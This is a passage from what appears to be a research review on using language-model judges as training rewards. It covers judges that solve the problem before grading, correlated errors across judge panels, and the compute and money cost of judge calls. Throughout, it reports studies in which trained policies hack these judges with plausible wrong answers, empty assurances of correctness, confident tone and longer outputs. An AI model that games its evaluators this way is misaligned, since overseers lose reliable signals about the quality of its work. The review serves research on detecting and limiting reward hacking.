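Zhou tested this limit on programming problems. A 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge's scores determined which one to keep. Zhou measured how far the judge's pass rate for the kept programs exceeded the share that worked. Writing a solution first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14B judge that wrote its own solutions had about the same gap as the 8B judge, at 0.225.

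Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that a much stronger judge can fail in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in repeated batches of eight, and the two best from each batch were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from the judge. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of tests.

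| Task and judge | Ordinary judging | Judge's own solution first | Judge's own attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Merging intervals, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parsing durations, Claude Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that did not touch. Under ordinary judging, Opus described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, did not make this mistake and was hardly fooled. On the duration task, Opus's own solution accepted invalid input. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as correct as that solution, passing two thirds of the separate tests but scoring 0.99.

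Gozel suggests having a judge attempt the tasks before using it, since this costs only pennies. The idea is sound, but three attempts per task are too few to predict much. If Opus solves the interval task one time in three, it would solve it twice in a row only about one time in nine, so its two clean runs may have been partly luck. Two other tasks showed no gap because Sonnet solved them from the start. Gozel founded a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but has published the tests and records needed to check the results.

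Few developers seem to use this method by default. Gozel examined 24 standard judge set-ups from eight software frameworks, and none required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work step by step with the candidate's answer already in view, similar to the recompute prompt that performed poorly for Zhou.

### Matching answers that aren't identical

The limit of 1 − s assumes that the comparison is always correct. A program can reliably compare two whole numbers, but a language model often has to decide whether two formulas or explanations are equivalent, and it can get this wrong. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) measured such errors on questions about solar cells. With the correct answer to compare against, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers, Qwen3-14B 10.3% and Qwen3-8B 17.0%.

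If a judge wrongly treats different answers as matching at a rate m, the limit becomes roughly (1 − s) + m. With s = 0.93 and m = 0.10, it rises from 0.07 to 0.17. The policy can also exploit these false matches, because it writes one of the two texts being compared. The contentless replies that Zhao and colleagues studied succeeded through this kind of comparison, even though the judge had a correct reference.

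### What could replace the judge's answer for open-ended tasks?

An essay or a piece of advice has no single answer to match. The judge could write its own essay and compare the policy's essay with it, but this would reward the policy for imitating the judge's style, just as using a human-written reference can reward the policy for imitating the reference's author.

The judge's own answer also might not be independent of the answers it grades. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before grading, when it can already see both candidate answers. In an example that Liu and colleagues published, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer that followed requirements the policy had invented, then marked the competing answer down for ignoring them. Zhou's judge resisted influence even though it could see the policy's answer, but no policy in that experiment had trained against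 a judge that answers first. Generating the judge's answer in a separate call, before the policy's answer enters the prompt, would keep that answer independent, though the policy's answer could still influence the later comparison.

Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead of an answer. Liu and colleagues tried something close to the rubric idea, though for a different reason. Their rubrics came from gpt-oss-120b, which saw only the user's request, so the policy couldn't influence them. The policies still hacked the non-reasoning judge that applied these rubrics. A judge can misapply even a rubric that was written independently and in advance. Executable tests, where they exist, avoid this problem because a program makes the decision.

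For factual claims, outside evidence could replace the judge's own answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that lets the judge answer from memory only when it is confident enough. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and grades again, and it can abstain if it is still unsure. The system uses labelled examples to set the confidence thresholds so that the share of errors among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. A trainer could leave out rollouts on which the judge abstains, but the error guarantee can stop holding during training, just as a calibration curve can.

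When no outside evidence can settle whether an answer is good, several instances of a model could debate it before deciding. *Debate as Reward* (2026) uses such a judge to reward scientific ideas. It compares more than 50 prompting strategies and favours precision, the share of accepted ideas that deserve acceptance, over finding every good idea. That is sensible for a reward, but the debaters read the policy's text before forming a view, so their verdicts lack the independence that limited false positives in mathematics.

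A more direct extension would break an open-ended task into questions with definite answers. In the ankle injury example, the judge could first state when an X-ray is necessary and how long to apply ice, without seeing the policy's advice, and then compare each answer with that advice. The limit of 1 − s would apply to each answer separately, subject to errors in matching. The limit would not cover tone, organization or claims that the questions omit, and none of these studies tested this method as a reward.

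## Do panels of judges fail together?

A judge that solves the problem first is harder to fool because its answer doesn't depend on the policy's. A panel is harder to fool if its judges make unrelated mistakes, because an answer that fools one of three judges will then usually not fool the other two. In practice, judges share many of their mistakes, and a policy gains most from exploiting the shared ones.

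### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Verga and colleagues in which a jury of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on several benchmarks. Panels do well on fixed answers because the judges' individual errors partly cancel. This probably also explains why Vaugrante and Hagendorff's three-model average came closer to human ratings.

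Suppose each of m judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by m²:

[m × σ² + m × (m − 1) × r × σ²] / m² = σ² × [r + (1 − r) / m]

Adding judges shrinks (1 − r) / m but leaves r unchanged. The table shows the variance of the mean error as a share of a single judge's error variance.

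| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, three judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between their verdicts on wrong answers, so a correlation of 0.35 is realistic. At that level, three judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and even a very large panel can't match three independent judges.

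Afrin and Shihab calculated the same measure for four reward models from three families and found them equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. This may be an underestimate, because they measured each model's error as the difference between its score and that of a model outside the panel. As they point out, any random error in the outside model shifts all of these differences together, so it looks like an error the panel shares.

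### Why training favours shared errors

Variance describes how far off the panel is on typical answers, but training moves the policy towards unusual ones. Suppose a confident tone raises one judge's score by 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the mean of the three rises by 0.1. If the tone raises all three scores by 0.3, the mean rises by 0.3. An error that all three judges share therefore raises the reward three times as much as the same error in one judge, and in a panel of nine it raises the reward nine times as much.

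A feature that one judge wrongly favors still brings some reward, unless other judges mark it down. GRPO can also undo the panel's dilution of that judge's error. If the rollouts in a group differ only in tone, a score difference of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a difference of 0.3.

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit for a simpler kind of optimization, in which a model writes K answers to a prompt and the panel keeps the one with the highest mean score. Apart from any error common to all K answers, the panel overrates its choice on average by at most

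√(2 × v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the mean error if the errors are normally distributed. With r = 0.35, the limit is 25% lower for three judges than for one. But it keeps rising with K, and three judges choosing among about 450 answers have the same limit as one judge choosing among 32. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, such a panel would slow hacking without stopping it.

The limit doesn't guarantee anything about an actual training run. It assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the same assumption holds whatever the search has already found. They say this condition can fail during policy training. They also derive a guarantee that replaces the assumption about extreme errors with a fixed range of scores and estimates the variance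 from labelled answers. On GSM8K, with 80 pairs of answers, this guarantee was too loose to be useful in all 855 settings they tried. A useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Their selection experiment shows a small benefit from a panel. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and five reward models chose among them. The panel chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overrated the chosen answers less. Still, the panel chose a right answer for only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one right answer among the 32. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not clearly improve on averaging the scores.

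A penalty for disagreement can't catch an error that all the judges share. If they all overrate an answer by 0.3, they agree perfectly, and the penalty is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the panel's own scores can reveal such errors without further assumptions. For example, if every judge gives an answer 0.9, it takes evidence from outside the panel to tell whether the answer deserves 0.9 or deserves 0.6 and was overrated by 0.3.

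### Requiring every judge to accept

A panel can also require unanimity, so that one rejection denies the reward. This is much stricter than averaging if the judges respond to different features of an answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* explains why unanimity helps less when they all respond to the same feature. In Zhou's model, wrong answers vary in plausibility, and every judge is more likely to accept the more plausible ones.

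Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of implausible wrong answers and 90% of plausible ones, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. The table shows the share of wrong answers that pass under three rules.

| Rule | Implausible | Plausible | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 97% | 54% |
| All three | 1% | 73% | 37% |

If the judges' errors were fully independent, all three would accept 17% (0.55³) of the mixed set. They accept 37% because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, unanimous acceptance rises from 37% to 73%. The majority rule accepts more plausible wrong answers than a single judge does, because two mistaken judges outvote a correct one.

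Zhou proves that under any voting rule where an extra acceptance never counts against an answer, the panel can't become less likely to accept wrong answers as they become more plausible. When every judge is nearly certain to accept a wrong answer, so is the panel. The proof assumes that every judge is swayed by plausibility. If one judge accepted only 5% of plausible wrong answers, a panel that required unanimity could accept at most 5% of them.

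The average correlation between judges also doesn't determine how often they all fail at once. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of the wrong answers, and the verdicts of any two are uncorrelated. If the number of judges who accept each wrong answer is always even, all three never accept the same one. If that number is always odd, all three accept the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. Afrin and Shihab cite a general proof by Chen (2026). A developer who wants to know how a panel that requires unanimity will perform therefore has to count how often its judges err together.

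### What ensembles of reward models showed

Earlier experiments used several trained reward models, usually called an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But after a policy had trained on one model's scores, the models' scores agreed less on the policy's answers, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds.

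Combining five models improved the choice among several sampled summaries, as measured by how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the initial policy.

| Reward models choosing the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining seeds. Judgments from PaLM 2, a separately trained language model, revealed more hacking than the larger model's scores did. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

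The policies also learned habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. A policy trained to be helpful ended up writing about half of its answers as lists. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of a factual error but makes them less informative.

The preference data does not fully explain these habits. People's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, but about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the data the reward models learned from, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

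### Training against panels of LLM judges

LLM judges from different developers might share fewer errors than judges that differ only in random seed, because their data and design also differ. Zhou tested this by training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and rewarding an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Share of answers accepted | Before training | After training |
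|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, by all three judges | 41% | 73% |
| Right answers, by all three judges | 77% | 79% |
| Wrong answers, by Qwen3-14B, outside the panel | 56% | 85% |

Accuracy didn't change, but by the end the panel accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The errors also transferred to Qwen3-14B, a judge that had never supplied the reward, though it belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel's members.

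Training against the panel may even have made the policy's errors convincing to more judges. When Zhou trained the policy on its own verdicts alone, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose less, from 57% to 77%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from one run and a larger set of questions.

The run with the policy's own verdicts also shows that requiring all three judges to agree can add little once the judges are unreliable. After training, the Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, the fewest of the three, and all three judges together accepted 55%. Shared errors explain only part of this, because independent judges with the same error rates would still have jointly accepted 47%. The Qwen and Gemma judges each accepted more than 90%. Shared errors mattered more before training, when the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers and independent judges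 would have accepted 24%.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried averaging instead of requiring unanimity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, and the reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?". When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with an answer key. But when training continued far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer was correct and repetitions of the final answer.

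The researchers then added Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo as evaluators and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. One low probability pulls this kind of average down sharply. If three evaluators give 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The policy therefore needed high probabilities from nearly all the evaluators, and it learned forms of reasoning that most of them rated highly even when the solution was wrong.

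Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", then repeated the experiment with a majority vote of five judges from different developers. They set the thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers, the same share as their strict single judges. The table shows how many capitals of former states the policies refused to name after training, out of those they had known before.

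| Training judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single judges (range of four) | 53% to 82% | 89% to 98% |
| Majority of five | 85% | 95% |

The panel did no better because the judges rejected the same right answers. When one of the four single judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Because every judge was so strict, chance explains some of this overlap, but not all of it. If the judges had rejected right answers at random at their actual rates, the figure would have been about 46% for Qwen's answers and 62% for Llama's.

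Yue and Vance fixed the panel's verdicts before training, so the policy couldn't influence them and this failure isn't reward hacking. The panel was also better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.96 on Qwen's answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 on Llama's, compared with 0.82 to 0.87. But this better average could not compensate for errors concentrated on one kind of question. The panel rejected 11 of the 12 former-state capitals that Qwen got right in training, and 10 of the 12 for Llama.

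A less strict panel might have done better. If its thresholds had been set so that it accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did, the panel would have rejected only two of those 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama, compared with four to eight for the single judges. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with this less strict panel. In their other runs, judges that rejected no more than two of the 12 answers caused the policy to refuse at most 12% of the known former-state capitals, so the benefit could be large, at least for Qwen.

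The same study suggests that errors shared by several judges also carry over to new questions more than errors made by only one. When one judge rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected, the policy's tendency to give such answers was only 9% as strong on new questions as on the training questions. When Yue and Vance also counted the errors that judges had in common, this figure rose to 26%. Much of the difference came from patterns in the form of the answer or the kind of question, which a policy can apply to questions it has never seen.

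The panel members in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tasks had short, checkable answers. Larger judges would make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the experiments don't show whether their remaining mistakes would be less similar.

### Are judges from different developers different enough?

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. Yue and Vance report that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. If this trend continues, newer judges may make fewer errors but share more of them, so a panel would improve less on its best member.

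Afrin and Shihab describe two other studies that also found correlated errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 language models. Kohli (2026) found that nine frontier judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

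Judges also share errors on programming tasks before any model is trained against them. In Zhou's test, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. But two of the three were Qwen models of different sizes, so this panel was less diverse than the one used for mathematics.

Sharing a prompt may also cause judges to make the same errors. In Zhou's test of choosing among 16 programs per problem, judges graded the same programs with a strict instruction and then with a more lenient one. Among the programs they chose, the share the judge passed minus the share that worked rose from −0.11 to +0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and from −0.09 to +0.16 for a Mistral model. A panel whose judges all receive the same lenient instruction could become too generous even if its models come from different developers.

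### Would judges with different tasks or evidence help?

Changing how a judge checks answers can matter more than using a model from a different developer. In two of Zhou's runs, a Gemma policy learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted when acting as the judge. A Qwen3-4B judge also accepted 62% of the policy's wrong answers in one run and 64% in the other. Requiring both Gemma and Qwen to accept an answer reduced these rates only to 54% and 61%. When the same Qwen model solved the problem itself before comparing answers, it accepted 0.5% and 1%.

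Giving a judge different evidence can have a similar effect. Yue and Vance's policies kept naming the former-state capitals when a single judge had the reference answers, but that judge also used a less strict threshold. With the strict threshold, the judge with references still caused refusals, though fewer of them were specific to former states.

When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the evaluator's prompts, accuracy stayed stable past the point in training where it had previously collapsed. With the true answer in 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined only slightly. Adding three more evaluators had not prevented the collapse.

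They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in their reward may also explain why 1% was enough. If empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by about 0.1. If the evaluator is given the true answer and assigns a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, the reward is about 9 lower than for a correct solution. One such comparison could outweigh nearly a hundred small gains from hacking. Their algorithm kept this penalty at full size because it didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, which would shrink the penalty, and the same 1% might then offer less protection.

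The benefit of adding a different kind of judge also depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. Suppose two ordinary judges work with a third that solves each problem before judging the answer. A wrong answer that convinces both ordinary judges gets two of the three votes, so a majority rule accepts it. If the panel averages its votes, that answer earns 0.67, while a less convincing wrong answer might earn 0.33. If a group contains no right answers, GRPO then reinforces the more convincing one. Giving the third judge a veto prevents this, because every wrong answer it rejects earns zero.

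But a veto leaves the ordinary judges with little to add. If the judge that solves the problem accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the others can at best remove some of that 1%, and they will also reject some right answers. Zhou's panel of three ordinary judges rejected 23% of right answers even before training. A judge that can solve a problem reliably may therefore work better alone than in a panel.

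Panels make more sense when no single check covers the whole task. For a medical answer, one member could look up the factual claims, another could recalculate the doses, and a third could check whether the answer addresses the patient's question. An answer would need to pass all three checks, so a confident tone that influenced one member couldn't make up for a wrong dose. Reflection AI's separate graders for unnecessary and withheld content divided the work in a similar way, but the developers changed other parts of the reward at the same time. Such a panel could plausibly work better than several general judges, but none of the panel experiments above tested this by training a policy against members with different tasks, tools or evidence.

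## What do extra judge calls cost per rollout?

Grading a rollout takes one call with a single judge and three with a panel of three. Order swapping, repeated sampling and separate grading of each criterion also add calls, and the numbers multiply when a developer combines these methods:

calls per step = prompts × rollouts per prompt × orders × panel members × repeated samples × criteria graded separately

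Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each. Scoring every rollout once with a single judge takes 64 × 8 = 512 calls per step. Using both orders, three judges and four samples of each verdict raises this to 512 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 calls per step, or about 6.1 million over 500 steps.

Comparing every pair of rollouts in a group of n in both orders takes n(n − 1) judge calls per prompt, or n − 1 per rollout. That is 56 calls per prompt for a group of 8 and 240 for a group of 16. Comparing each rollout with a fixed baseline in both orders takes only 2 calls per rollout, or 16 and 32 per prompt for the same groups. Long rubrics can require more calls than either method. Grading 26 criteria separately with three judges takes 78 calls per rollout.

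In some designs, the number of calls depends on what the policy writes. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a policy to check a claim by asking and answering questions about a document. The judge tries to reach a verdict from all the answers, tries again with each answer left out in turn, and makes three checks on each question. For n questions, this takes about 4n + 1 calls, or 13 for three questions. The researchers considered it too expensive to train on all of the roughly 17,000 claims left after filtering, so they selected about 5,000.

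### Converting calls to money and computation

Suppose each call reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200, the average output length of the medium-reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for an open model of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and $0.25 and $2.00 for GPT-5-mini. At these prices, a call costs $0.0001 with the open model and $0.000775 with GPT-5-mini.

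| Arrangement | Calls per rollout | Calls over 500 steps | Open 9B judge | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 1 | 256,000 | $26 | $198 |
| Baseline comparison in both orders | 2 | 512,000 | $51 | $397 |
| All pairs in both orders | 7 | 1.8 million | $179 | $1,389 |
| Two orders, three judges, four samples | 24 | 6.1 million | $614 | $4,762 |
| 26 criteria, three judges | 78 | 20.0 million | $1,997 | $15,475 |

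These figures assume that all panel members cost the same and all calls are equally long. A comparison costs more because its prompt contains a second answer, and a bare yes or no costs less. Reasoning can change the cost more than either. A GPT-5-mini call costs about three times as much as in the table if it produces 982 output tokens, the average for Liu and colleagues' long-reasoning judge.

Reward hacking can also make each judge call more expensive. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the answers nearly tripled in length, so by the end the judge had to read roughly 900 more tokens per call.

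For developers who run their own judge, extra calls use GPU time. By the usual estimate, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore needs about 64 trillion operations to generate a 1,000-token rollout and train on it. A judge with 5.1 billion active parameters, such as gpt-oss-120b, needs about 17 trillion operations for a 1,700-token call, or 27% of the policy's total. With 24 calls per rollout, judging would take 6.5 times as much computation as generating the rollout and training on it. Actual GPU time also depends on how efficiently the hardware runs each model.

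### Measured overheads

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measured the cost of using gpt-oss-120b as a judge while training a policy that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward still came from an exact match with the correct answer. The judge only determined which searches in a successful rollout got more credit.

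| | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without judge | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |
| With judge | 5 | 11.7 | 58.5 |

Training took 33% longer but used 66% more GPU-hours. Half of the extra 23.3 GPU-hours came from the judge's own GPU, and the other half came from the four training GPUs, which were occupied for 2.9 hours longer.

A dedicated GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The judge's scores affected only about 15,800 search rounds in successful rollouts, an average of one every 2.7 seconds over the whole run. If the judge's GPU had spare capacity, a second verdict on each round might have cost little more. Extra calls become expensive when they use up that capacity or leave the training GPUs idle.

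Wan and colleagues reduced this waiting for policies that operate a computer through its screen. Their judge, SeekJudge, summarizes each action and the resulting change on the screen, then uses the summaries to assess the whole attempt. The summaries don't depend on later actions, so the judge can write them while the computer carries out the next action. The table shows average seconds per round of interaction, where overhead is time not spent running the policy or the computer.

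| When the judge works | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| After the attempt ends | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| Partly during the attempt | 48.8 | 7.9 |

Overlapping cut the overhead by 57% but the total time by only 17%. Overlapping helps here because the GPUs would otherwise be idle while the computer responds. An essay judge usually needs the complete essay before it can start, but it could grade short rollouts while longer ones are still being written. Overlapping doesn't change the number of calls in either case.

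A small specialized judge can lower the cost of each call. SeekJudge uses a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model and costs about a hundredth as much per attempt as a Codex agent running GPT-5.5. On a benchmark of difficult attempts, its F1 score for agreement with human verdicts was 74.2, compared with 77.9 for Codex. But fine-tuning the judge took about 41 hours on eight GPUs. Each policy training run took about a day on eight faster GPUs, so the fine-tuning is easier to justify if many runs use the same judge.

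*PAIR* (Kim, In et al., 2026) replaces the judge with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the policy's internal activations whether its latest step is correct. The policy has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and measured its success rate on two benchmarks.

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
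|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge at every step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| Probe at every step | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| Probe, with each step also compared to earlier ones | 24.9% | 45.0% |

The judge and the plain probe did about equally well, given that the judge's results varied by 3 to 4 percentage points between runs. The last row doesn't show that probes are better, because the extra comparison between steps could also help a judge. A probe fitted before training could become inaccurate as the policy's activations change, much as a calibration curve can.

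### One random order instead of two

Averaging a rollout's scores over both orders takes two judge calls. Choosing one order at random, with equal probability, takes one call and gives the same reward on average. But the random choice adds a variance of (s₁ − s₂)²/4 to the reward, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores in the two orders.

This noise can be large if position bias is strong. In the earlier example with a slot bias of d = 2, a rollout as good as the baseline scored 0.881 in one slot and 0.119 in the other, so a random order gives its reward a standard deviation of 0.381. The better rollout in that example scores 0.111 higher on average. If the trainer chose an order separately for each rollout, the order would often affect the reward more than quality would.

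The trainer should therefore choose the order once for the whole group. The better rollout then leads by 0.072 in one slot and 0.150 in the other, so it ranks higher every time, and its average lead is still 0.111.

Even so, the same average reward doesn't guarantee the same average update, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Take the earlier case where position bias is weaker for the better of two rollouts:

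| | Rollout equal to the baseline | Better rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured slot | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Disfavoured slot | 0.119 | 0.622 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.500 | 0.720 |

With only these two rollouts in the group, the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. If the order is random, the better rollout wins only half the time, so its average advantage is zero. Averaging its scores over both orders gives it +1 every time. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, a random order still favours the better rollout on average, because it wins by a much larger margin than it loses by.

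### One random judge instead of a panel

The same reasoning applies to a panel of three judges that averages its scores. Choosing one of the judges at random gives the same expected reward with a third of the calls. The same judge has to grade every rollout in a group, because if one judge typically gives 0.4 and another 0.8, two equally good rollouts could receive very different rewards.

Under standard GRPO, using one randomly chosen judge for each group can limit a single judge's bias better than using the panel's mean. In the earlier example, where only one of three judges favours a confident tone, the mean dilutes that judge's error, but GRPO's scaling restores it to full size in every group. With a random judge, the tone affects scores in only a third of the groups. In the other groups, if the rollouts differ only in tone, they all get the same score and the policy learns nothing, so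 the bias has a third of the effect overall. Random errors in the scores would weaken this contrast, and a real strength that only one judge rewards would lose influence in the same way. None of the training runs discussed so far tests replacing the panel's mean with a random judge.

One randomly chosen judge call can't replace a rule that combines several calls without averaging them. If three judges give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the median is 0.9 and the minimum is 0.3, but a randomly chosen judge gives 0.7 on average. Similarly, judging two responses in one random order gives the same average reward as judging them in both orders if a split verdict earns half the reward. When a split verdict counts as a loss, the random order gives a higher average reward because it still wins half of those cases.

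When judges vote, the trainer can also skip calls that can't change the verdict. If acceptance must be unanimous, it can stop after the first rejection. If the majority decides, it needs the third judge only when the first two disagree. In the earlier example, where half of the wrong answers were plausible, this would reduce the calls per wrong answer from 3 to about 2.0 for a unanimous panel and about 2.25 for a majority panel.

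### Sharing a prompt between verdicts

Most of the tokens in a set of related calls are repeated. If a judge grades 26 criteria separately, it reads the same instructions, question and answer 26 times. Many systems can cache the computation for text at the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way. Suppose the shared text has 1,500 tokens and each criterion has 40:

| How the judge grades the criteria | Calls | Input tokens to process |
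|---|---|---|
| Separately, without caching | 26 | 40,040 |
| Separately, with the shared text cached | 26 | 2,540 |
| All in one prompt | 1 | 2,540 |

Putting all the criteria in one prompt saves calls but lets each criterion influence the verdicts on the others. Caching reduces input by the same amount while keeping the criteria separate. It doesn't reduce the output, so 26 separate explanations could still cost more than one combined answer. Dropping half of the criteria at each step, as in *Rubric Dropout*, would also halve the separate calls.

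Wan and colleagues tested caching on their own servers. When the judge returned to the same case, the system reused all the text from the previous request and processed only the new text. They therefore count repeated input as free, though a commercial provider may still charge for it.

Caching works best when the rollout comes last in the prompt, after the instructions, the question and the baseline or reference answer, because those are the same for every rollout in a group. This order also keeps the rollout in the same slot throughout the group. Repeated samples from one judge can reuse the cache for the entire prompt. Reversing the order of two answers limits reuse to the text before the first answer, and judges built on different models can't share a cache.

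A single call can also grade several answers. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) used this to label search results. In one call, the judge answered five yes-or-no questions about each of ten documents, producing 50 verdicts. In another part of the method, the judge scored ten documents together, which gave 45 pairwise preferences from one call.

In reinforcement learning, one prompt could similarly contain all eight rollouts for a question, cutting the calls per step from 512 to 64. But each rollout would have a different position in the list, so position bias wouldn't cancel within the group. Schmidt and colleagues drew many overlapping sets of documents, and repeating the call with the rollouts reshuffled would help in the same way, though it would add back some of the calls saved. A rollout could also include text that influences how the judge reads the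 others, which isn't a concern with documents that no one is training to score well.

### Saving the expensive judge for uncertain cases

A cheap judge could grade every rollout and pass only the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Badshah and colleagues' judge similarly searches the web only when it is uncertain. At the prices above, using the 9B judge on every rollout and GPT-5-mini on 20% of them would cost about a third as much as using GPT-5-mini on all of them.

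Two problems reduce the benefit in training. The first is that different judges would score rollouts in the same group. If the trainer sends the whole group to the expensive judge whenever one rollout is uncertain, the saving mostly disappears. If each of eight rollouts has a 20% chance of being uncertain, 83% of groups would contain at least one (1 − 0.8⁸). The share would be lower if uncertain rollouts cluster on the same prompts.

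The second problem is more serious. A policy that has learned to fool the cheap judge may produce wrong answers that this judge accepts with confidence, and those answers would never reach the expensive judge.

The expensive judge can instead check every rollout that the cheap judge accepts, with a reward only for those that both accept. This applies the same rule to all rollouts in a group. If the cheap judge accepts 30% of rollouts, the expensive judge checks only that 30%, which are the answers that could get an undeserved reward. The cost rises as the policy improves or gets better at fooling the cheap judge. Correct answers that the cheap judge rejects still get no reward.

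### Repeats, a stronger judge or checks?

Sampling a verdict four times quadruples the cost and halves the judge's random error, but it leaves the judge's bias unchanged and can make a biased judge more consistently wrong.

Suppose a plain answer is better than a confident one by 0.1, but the judge adds 0.2 for confidence. Each verdict also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one call per answer, the judge ranks the worse answer first 64% of the time. Averaging eight calls per answer raises this to 84%, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

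Noise also averages out over rollouts, so a developer has to decide whether to buy more verdicts per rollout or more rollouts. Let G be the cost of writing and training on a rollout, and J the cost of one judge call. Let v be the variance between rollouts from everything except the judge's random error, and τ² the variance of that error in a single call. With n rollouts and k calls for each, a simple model gives

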